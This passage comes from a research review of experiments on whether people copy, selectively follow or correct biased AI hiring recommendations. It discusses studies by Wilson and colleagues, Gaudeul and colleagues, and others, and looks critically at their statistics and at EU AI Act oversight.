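| Moving | First | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving | All four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | First | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing | All four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | First | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping | All four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

People chose significantly more women with the fair order than with TaskRabbit's (p < 0.001). When Sühr and colleagues allowed the effect to vary by job and slate, one of their two tests confirmed the difference only for participants' first pick and top two picks. Judging by first picks, an employer hiring one person to help with a move would have chosen a woman about one time in ten with TaskRabbit's order and more than one time in four with the fair order.

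At least half of the increase in first picks also appeared with the random order. Much of the benefit therefore came from removing an order that put women near the bottom, rather than from the particular order that replaced it.

Sühr and colleagues also swapped the genders, so that each slate had seven women and three men. The fair order then increased the number of men chosen. For moving jobs, men's share of all picks rose from 26 to 31 percent. People seem to respond to a candidate's position in the order, whichever gender benefits.

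They did not follow the order blindly, though. On one slate, the men had completed far more tasks than the women, and on another, hardly anyone had completed any. For moving jobs, the fair order raised women's share of all picks by 2 percentage points on the first slate and 10 points on the second. Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking works better when the women's records resemble the men's. The results for the other jobs support this less. For shopping, the increase was slightly larger on the slate with unequal records.

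This experiment is more convincing evidence than Peng and colleagues' that the choice of algorithm can change who gets picked. But every participant saw a list supposedly ranked by a computer, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the algorithms made people less biased than they would have been on their own. The task also had no right answers, and proportional picks are not necessarily fair when the women and men on a slate have different records.

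### When only the explanation changes

Two models can give identical advice and still affect people differently if people see how the models reached it. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) showed this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants read biographies and decided, with the help of a recommendation, whether each person was a professor or a teacher.

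The experimenters trained two models on different vocabularies. One relied on gendered words and the other on words related to the job. Both made the same recommendations, and their errors followed the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women. One group of participants saw the first model's most influential words highlighted, another saw the second model's, and a third saw the recommendations without explanation.

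Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But participants overruled more of the stereotypical recommendations when the highlighted words were gendered, for example by classifying more women as professors. This made the error rates for women and men more equal. When the highlighted words were related to the job, participants followed more of these recommendations, and the error rates became less equal.

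McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points in how often participants overruled the advice. The additional overrides were no more accurate than the others. Participants distrusted a model that appeared to use gender, and this happened to shift their errors in a way that evened out the rates.

People could presumably fail to suspect gender bias in a model that relied on gender through less obviously gendered words. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that avoiding openly gendered words does not make a model's decisions fair.

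An audit of a model's recommendations is not enough to predict the model's effect on a team, because the same recommendations can lead to more even or less even choices depending on what the screen shows beside them. Participants in Peng and colleagues' experiment saw no explanations, so explanations cannot account for the difference between the experiment's two models.

### Language models as advisers

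Language models differ a great deal on the same kind of biographies. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) gave 30,000 biographies to 16 small open language models and had each model choose an occupation for each biography from the list of 28. The models had between 0.36 billion and 9 billion parameters and no special training for the task. The table shows three of the smaller ones.

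| Model | Gender gap in predicted occupations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.3% | 47.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 13.3% | 28.7% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 24.3% | 13.9% |

This gender gap, unlike the gap in TPR, compares the occupations that a model assigns to women with those it assigns to men. It is half the sum, across all occupations, of the absolute difference between the share of women and the share of men whom the model assigns to each one. Statisticians call this measure the total variation distance.

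An unbiased model can score badly on this measure because women and men in the collection have different occupations. The numbers in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* imply that a model with no errors would have a gap of about 23 percent. A model that called everyone a professor would have a gap of zero, so the low gap of SmolLM2-1.7B, which gets fewer than three in ten biographies right, is no reason to prefer it as an adviser. Its gap in TPR on balanced slates would be more informative.

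That comparison included no people, so it shows only that the advice would differ. The same is true of the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, in which the direction of bias reversed between older and newer language models.

Other experiments use people but no real models. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), the experimenters decided how strongly the recommendations favoured candidates of one race, and participants' choices closely followed the recommendations. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, likewise compared biased and unbiased recommendations of their own. Writing the recommendations gives experimenters precise control over the advice, but a real model's errors are not spread evenly. They may fall on biographies that people also find hard, or on ones where the mistake is obvious, which could affect how many errors people correct.

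Kaya and Bogers note that studies comparing the fairness of people, AI and the two together in hiring are still scarce. An experimenter could test whether the type of model matters beyond the direction of its advice by giving each group of people recommendations from a different language model, with all the models equally accurate and equally biased on the slates used. If the groups' choices showed the same gender gap, the choice of model would matter only because some models give more biased advice than others, and people would be passing that bias on.

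## The view that people copy biased advice

If people mostly copy the advice they see, a hybrid team will be about as biased as its model, and having a person make the final choice will correct very little. The best evidence for this view comes from *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues. Participants chose men of different races at roughly equal rates when they had no advice, but biased advice made them far more likely to choose whichever race it favoured. The candidates were about equally good, so it is less clear that people would copy as readily if some were better than others.

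### The experiment

Wilson and colleagues recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 528 of them. Most had some experience of hiring or managing people, but they were not a sample of recruiters.

The experiment covered 16 occupations. Eight were high-status jobs with average salaries of about $110,000 to $135,000, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst. The other eight were low-status jobs that paid about $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper and usher. Each participant saw either only high-status jobs or only low-status ones.

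Every slate had five résumés. Two belonged to qualified White men and two to qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth man's work history was for a different job. Names such as Gary O'Brien indicated race, as did roles such as treasurer of an Asian Student Union. The experimenters included only men because their earlier audit of AI models had found larger gaps by race than by gender.

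ChatGPT-4o wrote eight work histories for each occupation. Forty people rated how qualified the candidates seemed, and the experimenters kept the four histories with the most similar ratings. Each history had only about five ratings, so small differences in quality may remain.

Participants had four minutes to choose three of the five men for an interview. They saw no advice on their first slate. On the other three slates, which came in random order, the advice appeared as a green check or a red cross beside each name. Neutral advice recommended one White man and one non-White man. Severely biased advice recommended both men of one group and neither of the other. Moderately biased advice favoured one group about as often as real models do.

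The experimenters simulated the advice instead of taking it from a model. Caliskan, the senior researcher, says in an article by the University of Washington that real hiring data are almost impossible to get. Three of the four researchers work at the university.

### Where the moderate bias came from

Wilson and colleagues took the moderate level from three embedding models, the same ones as in their audit. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If r is the vector for a résumé and d the vector for a job description, their cosine similarity is

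similarity = (r · d) / (|r| × |d|).

A screening tool can rank candidates by this number. The experimenters combined 64 work histories with 64 names and several sets of memberships to make 16,384 résumés, then ranked them for each job. Every history appeared with every name, so differences in work experience could not favor one race. For each pair of groups, they measured White men's share of the top 10 percent, which would be about half if a model ignored race.

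| Comparison | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black men | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| White and Asian men | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| White and Hispanic men | 61.0% | 77.0% |

The experimenters swapped the shares to create advice that favoured non-White men. No real model in their simulation had this bias on average, but a future model might.

The bias in the "moderate" advice varied widely. In the high-status occupations whose workforces least resemble the American population, White men got 98 percent of the top places in the comparison with Black men, nearly as extreme as the severe advice. In the more representative high-status occupations, they got 47 percent in the comparison with Hispanic men, which is close to neutral.

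The models also favoured White men for low-status jobs, which the stereotype links with non-White men. The paper still labels this moderate advice "congruent" with stereotypes, so the results are easier to follow by looking at which group the advice favoured.

### What people chose

Participants had three places to fill and two qualified men from each group, so anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured how often the two were White. The table compares this with the share of the advice that favoured White men.

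| Advice | Advice, high-status | People, high-status | Advice, low-status | People, low-status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.49 | – | 0.41 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Moderate, for White men | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Moderate, for non-White men | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Severe, for White men | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Severe, for non-White men | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

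For high-status jobs, severe advice moved the chance of a White majority from 49 percent to 90 or 9 percent, and moderate advice moved it to 75 or 25 percent. The changes for low-status jobs were similar, although the fall from 41 to 23 percent with moderate advice was not statistically significant.

The figure of 90 percent is easy to misread as the share of White men chosen. If p is the probability of a White majority, the selection rates are

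White men: (1 + p) / 2

Non-White men: (2 − p) / 2.

When severely biased advice favored White men for high-status jobs, p was 0.90, so participants chose about 95 percent of the qualified White men and 55 percent of the qualified non-White men. The ratio of the non-White rate to the White rate was 0.58. Someone who always followed the advice would have a ratio of 0.5, because at least one non-White man always got a place. With moderately biased advice, the ratio was 0.71, which is also below the American guideline of 0.8.

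The team was far more biased than people alone. It was slightly less biased than the severe advice, but not detectably less biased than the moderate advice. After exclusions, however, each estimate for moderate advice rests on roughly 70 slates and has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so people could have removed a fair amount of the bias without the experiment detecting it.

### Advice against stereotypes

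For high-status jobs, people followed advice favoring non-White men as readily as advice favoring White men, which they would not have done if they only accepted advice that confirmed their stereotypes. Without advice, 51 percent chose a non-White majority. With advice severely biased toward White men, only 10 percent did, so the advice moved about 81 percent of those who would otherwise have chosen a non-White majority. Advice severely biased toward non-White men also moved 81 percent of those who would otherwise have chosen a White majority.

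For low-status jobs, severely biased advice moved 74 percent towards White men, which went against the stereotype, and 67 percent towards non-White men, which fit it. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The effect of advice also did not differ significantly between the comparisons with Black, Asian and Hispanic men. Participants reported that society sees White men as having much higher status than Black or Hispanic men, but only slightly higher status than Asian men. If stereotypes determined whether people followed the advice, its effect should probably have been different in the comparison with Asian men.

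### Were people unbiased without advice?

Without AI advice, participants' choices were equal for high-status jobs, but for low-status jobs they chose a White majority only 41 percent of the time. Based on the published coefficients, this is about 2.5 standard errors below one half (p ≈ 0.01). So participants probably leaned slightly towards non-White men for low-status jobs, although Wilson and colleagues describe unaided choices as equal.

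This could reflect the stereotype about low-status work. It could also reflect an effort to favour minority candidates in general, since the difference between high- and low-status jobs was not significant and the figure for both combined was 45 percent (p = 0.06). The lean is much smaller than the effect of the advice.

### People who thought the advice was poor

At the end, about 53 percent of participants rated the advice good, 40 percent fair and 8 percent poor. Even those who rated it poor were affected by it. When the advice for high-status jobs severely favored non-White men, these participants were 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority than they had been without advice.

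Another 15 percent of all participants said the advice had not been important to their decisions. Severe advice changed these people's choices by only 4 points on average when it fitted racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people more easily recognise a bias when it matches a familiar stereotype, and can then discount it.

These groups are very small. Eight percent of 528 is about 42 people, and only about ten of them would have seen severe advice in any one direction for one kind of job. The ratings also came after the choices, so some people may have called the advice unimportant because they had already rejected it. We can fairly safely conclude that a low opinion of the advice did not make people immune to it, but the contrast between 4 and 49 points needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

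### The implicit association test

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the others took it afterwards. In the test, people use the same two keys to sort faces or names by race and words such as "competent" and "incapable" by status. Someone who sorts faster when White faces share a key with high-status words is said to associate White people with high status. Some employers use such tests in bias training.

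People made less stereotypical choices if they took the test first. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to prefer Black or Hispanic men for high-status jobs, and about 13 points less likely to prefer Asian men for low-status jobs. The University of Washington reported this as a 13 percent drop in bias.

The statistics are less convincing. The interaction between job status and task order was significant (p = 0.006), so taking the test first probably changed how differently people treated the two kinds of job. But none of the follow-up comparisons between particular groups was significant, including those behind the 13-point figures.

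The interaction also doesn't show that the test helped people resist biased advice. A general shift away from stereotypes would counteract advice that favours White men for high-status jobs but reinforce advice that favours non-White men for those jobs. Evidence that the test changed how people responded to the advice was weak (p = 0.06).

It is unclear why the test would work. Participants' scores did not help predict their choices, so any effect may not come from learning about one's own associations. Participants may have guessed what the study was about after sorting faces by race for five minutes. If so, a recruiter who took the test during annual training might forget it long before the next vacancy.

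### Did people copy the advice or use it to break ties?

A participant who liked all four qualified men still had to leave one out. The advice gave a reason to choose among them, and following it didn't mean picking a worse candidate because the men were about equally good. People may therefore have used the advice only to break ties, and might have ignored it if it had favoured a clearly weaker candidate.

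Participants in the experiment had some reason to trust the advice. The instructions said that some details in the profiles had been removed or altered for privacy, so participants could reasonably have assumed that the AI had more information than they did. The AI also never recommended the unqualified man, the one candidate whose suitability participants could easily check.

Wilson and colleagues had good reason to use equally qualified candidates, since a preference for White men who were better qualified would not have been evidence of bias. But because the candidates were equal, the experiment cannot show how much quality people would give up to follow advice.

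Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that biased advice threatens people's ability to decide for themselves. They assume that participants' unaided choices expressed their own beliefs and values. If many of those choices were closer to random picks between equal candidates, the advice overrode fewer convictions than it seems from the numbers.

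The recruiter's reasoning matters less to the rejected candidates. If every tie on every slate goes to White men, equally qualified non-White men will get fewer interviews.

Some evidence suggests that people also copy biased advice when there is a right answer. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants sorted images in a made-up medical task with help from a biased AI. They made the same errors as the AI, and kept making them after its help ended. Participants only had to judge whether an image had more dark or more light cells. People could do this well by themselves, so they were not using the AI's advice to break ties.

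*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a similar task to test whether warnings help. Students who read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions than students who read that it was right 80 percent of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about AI errors and bias also helped. But even with a warning, people with the AI's help made more errors than people who worked alone.

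Sorting cells is very different from choosing job candidates, and a recruiter has more to lose from a bad choice than a student has from a wrong click. Peng and colleagues' experiment is closer to recruitment and also had right answers, yet people there often did not follow good advice. So the rate of copying in Wilson and colleagues' experiment may well be higher than it would be on slates whose candidates differ clearly.

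An experiment could test this by making the recommended candidates gradually weaker. If people stop following the advice as soon as they notice the difference, tie-breaking explains most of the result. If they keep following it, employers will lose good candidates as well as treat some groups unfairly.

### Other features of the design

Wilson and colleagues asked for three picks so that participants would have to favour one group. They also considered this more realistic than choosing between two résumés. But it meant that nobody could express indifference. With two picks, a participant who saw no difference could have chosen one man from each group, and biased advice might have had less effect.

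The slate without advice always came first so that earlier recommendations could not influence it. This was a risk because *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI become more biased themselves. But the fixed order also meant that people were fresher when they chose alone, and tiredness could have made them rely more on the advice later. Tiredness cannot explain why their choices moved in opposite directions depending on the advice, and neutral advice, which also came later, produced fairly even choices.

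The exclusions are more of a concern. Participants completed 2,300 slates, and the analysis used 1,526. The experimenters first removed 345 slates on which the participant had chosen the unqualified man, which they treated as a sign of inattention. They then removed 429 first-wave slates with neutral or moderate advice, after finding that this advice had recommended candidates in the wrong proportions. They kept the first-wave slates with severe advice or no advice, where responses did not differ significantly from those in later waves.

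The first exclusion, for inattention, probably makes copying look somewhat more common than it was. A participant who read nothing and picked three of the five men at random would have a 60 percent chance of including the unqualified man, compared with 33 percent for one who also read nothing but picked the two men with green checks and a third at random. The exclusion therefore removes careless people who ignore the advice more often than careless people who follow it. The size of this effect depends on how many participants were careless, which is hard to know.

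Participants also had little at stake. They earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes of work, whichever men they chose, and would never work with any of them. Experience of hiring or managing people did not noticeably change the results, but managing a few employees is different from screening candidates for a living. Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced recruiters. Some of these recruiters do override advice, as the evidence for the next view shows.

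### Follow-ups in 2026

No one seems to have directly replicated the result yet, but it has spread, sometimes inaccurately. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) wrongly describes the participants as recruiters. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) attributes the 90 percent figure to moderately biased advice, but it comes from the severely biased advice. This error matters because the severe advice was deliberately extreme, while the moderate advice was meant to imitate real models.

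*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses the audit whose method was used to set the moderate level, but does not repeat the experiment with people. In another new study, Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters on a real job platform produced fairer lists when they deliberated more, which simple copying would not easily explain. However, they measured gender bias, and their recruiters did not have a four-minute limit.

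Wilson and colleagues have released their data and analysis code. A replication could use their slates but recruit professionals, to test whether the result depends on who is choosing. Another could keep the same kind of participants and make the candidates unequal, to test whether the result depends on ties between candidates.

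## The view that people use advice to suit their own preferences

In selective adherence, people follow advice more when it fits their preferences or stereotypes, whereas people who copy advice follow it whichever candidate benefits. This selectivity could make people more biased with AI advice than without it, even if the model had no bias. For instance, a recruiter who leans towards men could accept most of the model's recommendations of men and reject many of its recommendations of women.

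The experimental evidence for selective adherence is weak. People's preferences clearly affect whom they choose with AI advice, but they also affect whom people choose without it. In a large experiment with professionals, preferences had about the same influence in both cases.

### Telling selective adherence from copying

In this example, a woman and a man are equally good candidates, and the advice recommends the man. The table gives invented figures for how often people choose him.

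| Chooser | No advice | Advice, followed equally | Advice, followed selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers men | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| Prefers women | 40% | 50% | 42% |

When advice to choose the man moves both groups equally, by 10 points, people who prefer men still match it more often, 70 percent of the time against 50 percent for people who prefer women. This difference can be mistaken for selective adherence. With selective adherence, the advice moves people who prefer men by 18 points and people who prefer women by only 2, so the difference between the groups grows from 20 points to 36. If everyone copied the advice, there would be no difference, because everyone would choose the man.

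So a study has to show both that people agree more often with advice they like and that the advice widens the difference between the groups.

### Teachers with low scores

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, proposed that people give more weight to algorithmic advice that confirms their beliefs, as they do with other information, and tested this in the Netherlands. Earlier research on American courts was consistent with this idea. Stevenson had found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a low risk score when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white.

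Participants acted as members of a school board that had three new teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score predicting her future performance, which was 4, 6 or 8 out of 10. The teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to trust. Some read that the scores came from a machine learning algorithm, and others that they came from human consultants. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

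To test for selective adherence, the experimenters gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or the Moroccan surname El Amrani. The table shows the percentage of participants who followed the score and let her go. Like the original analysis, it covers only participants of Dutch descent.

| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
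| Citizens, 2020 | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, 2020 | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, 2021 | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, 2021 | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Of 383 citizens, 47 (12.3 percent) followed a low score for El Amrani, and 35 of 409 (8.6 percent) followed one for a teacher with a Dutch surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat the difference as significant because they had predicted its direction, which allows a one-sided test (p = 0.042). The usual two-sided p-value is 0.083.

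Nearly all of this difference came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought it came from an algorithm, the difference was 1 percentage point, far too small to distinguish from chance. The difference did not vary significantly between the two groups (p = 0.147), so people may respond to both sources in the same way. But the experiment offers very little direct evidence of selective adherence to algorithms.

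The result did not replicate among 1,345 civil servants. They were less likely to follow a low score for El Amrani (5.0 percent) than for a teacher with a Dutch surname (8.3 percent), and this reversal was statistically significant (p = 0.020).

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the reversal mainly to the childcare benefits scandal, over which the Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that took nationality into account, and had wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud. A third of the civil servants named the scandal as an example of how public bodies use algorithms. It may have made them more alert to discrimination, or more eager to appear unprejudiced on a survey panel with links to the government. The citizens' result may also have been due to chance.

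Another problem with the design is that the Moroccan surname only appeared on the teacher with the lowest score. A participant who would have let El Amrani go whatever her score therefore looks the same as one who trusted the score more because of her name. To separate prejudice from selective adherence, an experimenter would also have to show El Amrani with a high score, or with no score at all.

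The experiments are better evidence against simple copying. In these two samples and an earlier one of 605 citizens, 77 to 89 percent of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment copied advice closely, but they were choosing among candidates who were about equally good. Most of the Dutch participants rejected the score, and they had a clear reason to do so.

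### The European Commission's experiment

In an experiment for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested professionals, including a group that received no advice. They published it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) and, at greater length, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

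The applicants were 528 real people in Italy and Germany. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a lending game, in which they received money and decided how much of the proceeds to pay back. The experimenters used the results to train AI systems that predicted who would do well.

The researchers built two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality, which made it somewhat less accurate.

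In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. Half worked in human resources and chose whom to hire to do the sums. The others worked in banking and chose whom to lend to. About a third of each group had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one.

The choices had small but real consequences. A professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed, and applicants earned €4.30 if someone hired them. This weakens the objection that participants had no reason to care.

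The professionals saw the same six characteristics for every applicant. Those with an AI also saw a grade from −− to ++ for each characteristic and for the applicant overall. The fair AI gave no grade for gender or nationality. Participants read that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, or that relying on the fair AI ensured that they did not.

### Whom the professionals chose without advice

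Gaudeul and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic affected the unaided choices. The part of their equation that concerns gender and nationality is

P(first applicant chosen) = 0.500 + 0.042W − 0.028I − 0.035F.

W is 1 if the first applicant is a woman and the second a man, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if they have the same gender. The variable I compares Italians with Germans in the same way, and F compares applicants from the other country with applicants from the chooser's own.

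The professionals chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54 percent of the time. This preference came from those in human resources, since those in banking showed no gender bias.

Being a foreigner lowered an applicant's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points. When a German chose between an Italian and a German, both nationality effects counted against the Italian, who was chosen about 44 percent of the time. When an Italian made the same choice, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and the Italian applicant was chosen about 51 percent of the time.

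One step up on the four-step interview scale added 3.2 points, so gender and nationality mattered about as much as a slightly better interview. These estimates compare applicants who looked alike on paper, not applicants who performed equally well, so they measure bias less directly than a gap in TPR does.

The professionals' choices were also very noisy. The applicants' characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the variation in those choices, and the professionals' picks performed no better than random ones would have.

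### What the two AIs changed

The preference for women disappeared when people used the fair AI. The generic AI, which favoured men, turned that preference into a bias against women, at least among male professionals. It also made people choose fewer Italians. The fair AI did not change how often Germans turned down Italian applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues present these effects in charts without giving the numbers, but their results for unaided choices allow a rough check on the claim about the fair AI. The preference for women was only just significant without advice, with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. If the fair AI reduced it to exactly zero, and the estimate with the fair AI is about as precise as the one without, the p-value for the change would be between 0.07 and 0.17. The fair AI may well have reduced gender bias, but chance could also explain the difference.

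Nationality bias remained, which raises doubt about whether the reduction is real. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that the unaided choices showed no significant bias against Italians overall, so the fair AI had little to remove on average. However, the two countries differed. German professionals favoured Germans without advice, and they still did so with the fair AI.

A partial explanation is that the fair AI gave no grade for nationality. It neither told people to ignore nationality nor gave Italians better grades to offset any bias against them, so a German who wanted to hire Germans could look at the grades and still choose the German.

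The same was true of gender, but the professionals may have held their views on gender less firmly. Before they started, they rated nationality as more important than gender, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer their own nationality. They were almost evenly split on gender, with 51 percent stating a preference for men. The weak lean towards women in their choices may therefore not have been deliberate, and it might have faded once they had grades to look at. The experiment did not test this explanation.

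### Why people followed both AIs equally often

Gaudeul and colleagues found no difference in how much people followed the fair and unfair AI, even though participants knew which kind they had. The researchers had expected people to follow the fair AI more.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary for the public, presents this as a sign that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination. But people paid little attention to either system. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better than the other's, people chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Because people followed the systems so little, a moderate difference between the two AIs' effects would be hard to detect.

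Participants' ratings of fairness, accuracy and their own understanding were also about the same for the fair AI as for the other one. One possible reason is that the two AIs gave similar grades for education, income and interviews, so anyone who looked mainly at those would have noticed little difference.

Not everyone prioritized fairness, either. On a scale from 1 (choosing the applicants most likely to perform well) to 4 (giving everyone a fair chance), the average answer was 2.7. In interviews with 13 of the participants, professionals described their role as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

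People who reported relying on the AI were not significantly more likely to follow its recommendations. An employer who asks recruiters whether they use the recommendations may therefore learn little about how the recommendations affect their choices.

### Did people follow the AI selectively?

The professionals had stated their preferences before making any choices, so Gaudeul and colleagues could test whether those preferences mattered more with advice than without. People who said they preferred women or Italians chose more of them, but these preferences influenced choices about as much with the fair AI or the generic AI as with no AI.

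This is also evidence against a worry that Gaudeul and colleagues take from the economist T. A. Khan, that even an unbiased AI could help people discriminate more precisely. A manager who prefers men, but not enough to accept a much weaker candidate, could use accurate grades to find the cases in which the man is nearly as good as the woman. If professionals had done this, their preferences should have had more influence on their choices with the fair AI.

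In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. The two statements are compatible, because people agree more often with advice that matches their preferences, even when the advice influences everyone equally. But only the test of influence is evidence about selective adherence.

Comparisons between groups of professionals are less clear. The generic AI moved men further towards choosing men than it moved women, as selective adherence would predict. Gaudeul and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the result for nationality. They write in one passage that the AI's preference for Germans had a larger effect on Italian professionals, who had not been biased against Italians on their own, and in another that it had a larger effect on German professionals.

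The experiment doesn't rule out selective adherence. The advice changed so few choices that the experiment could easily have missed differences in how much it influenced different people. It is fairer to conclude that professionals already had preferences and that AI advice did not visibly remove or strengthen them.

### From pairs to slates

Choosing between two applicants is simpler than choosing from a slate. The professionals compared six labelled characteristics of two people, whereas a recruiter with eight profiles has 28 possible pairs to compare and a lot of text to read. Advice may have more influence when the task is harder, because the advice takes more work to check.

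A slate also gives people an obvious way to be even-handed. A recruiter who picks four of eight candidates can choose two women and two men. When the choice is between one woman and one man, the recruiter can only balance the result over several pairs.

How the advice is displayed may also matter. With the generic AI, a row of the table could show "Female" beside a poor grade. Few real hiring tools would show this so openly, and a recruiter who saw only an overall score would be much less likely to notice the problem.

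### Correcting scores without noticing the bias

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested whether people would notice a bias without being told about it. Their 260 German-speaking participants, most of whom had no experience in human resources, helped fill two jobs, one for an AI manager and one for a software developer. For each job they saw eight male candidates, each with a photograph, a short career history and a score from 0 to 100 that supposedly came from a hiring algorithm. They could change any score with a slider.

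Two of the eight men had Turkish names, and each had a German counterpart with equivalent qualifications. For half the participants, the two men in each pair had nearly the same score. For the other half, the Turkish man's score was 10 points lower, and no Turkish applicant reached the final selection of two.

People who saw the biased scores made more changes (p = 0.005) and were more often dissatisfied with the final selection (p = 0.022). The effect on the amount of change was small, accounting for under 2 percent of the variation. On average, participants raised the Turkish men's scores and lowered the Germans', although individuals made changes in both directions.

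Yet only 54 of the 130 people who saw biased scores (42 percent) said that the algorithm had favoured Germans. That may overstate how many noticed the bias, because 15 of the 130 people who saw unbiased scores said the same. If a similar share of the first group would have said so whatever scores they saw, only about a third of that group noticed the bias.

People who changed the scores more were no more likely to report a bias. They may have seen that one man deserved a better score without seeing that the two men with low scores had something in common. This kind of correction helps the applicants on the screen, but the employer doesn't learn that the algorithm will treat the next Turkish applicant the same way.

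The evidence that attitudes affected reliance is weak. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach correlated three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with the amount of change for each of the two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was significant (r = −0.156, p = 0.012), and it suggests that people with warmer feelings made slightly more changes for the manager job. With six tests, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

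The measure also counts changes in either direction, so someone who marked the Turkish men down further would appear to have resisted the advice. Judging by its p-value, the correlation includes participants who saw unbiased scores and had no bias to resist. A better test would include only the participants who saw biased scores and measure whether those with negative attitudes restored fewer of the missing 10 points.

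Participants with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were somewhat less likely to report a bias (p = 0.003). This fits the idea that people overlook a bias they agree with, but these feelings explained only about 5 percent of the variation in who reported a bias.

### When employers have their own idea of fairness

Preferences do not always come from prejudice. In the TaskRabbit experiment by Sühr and colleagues, some people deliberately chose candidates from the bottom of the list to give those with little experience a chance. Others knowingly favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another, so looking at a single job would show only the favouritism.

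The fair order changed whom people chose, but they did not adopt the algorithm's target. The target was 42 percent women near the top of the list, to match TaskRabbit as a whole. Women's share of all picks instead stayed close to their share of the slate.

Sühr and colleagues report that fair ranking helps less for jobs where employers have a persistent gender preference, as selective adherence would predict. The average shares do not show this clearly. Women did worst in moving jobs when the order was random, so the preference for men was presumably strongest there. Compared with the random order, the fair order raised women's share of all picks by 1.2 percentage points for moving, 1.9 for event staffing and 1.6 for shopping. Compared with TaskRabbit's own order, the gain was largest for moving, at 5.2 points, so people who leaned towards men still responded to an order that favoured women.

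### Human review under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including hiring tools. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the overseer's task includes protecting fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, as well as addressing errors of accuracy. The requirement does not apply to hiring tools yet. An amending law, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the date for high-risk uses such as employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Garrigues. Frequent overrides would not prove that the human review employers use to meet the requirement works. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment went against even the clearest recommendations almost half the time, yet the generic AI still reduced the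 number of Italians they chose, and the fair AI left the Germans' preference for Germans in place. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. To find out whether it does, an employer would have to compare the reviewers' final choices with the model's recommendations for each group.

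## The view that advice can make selection fairer

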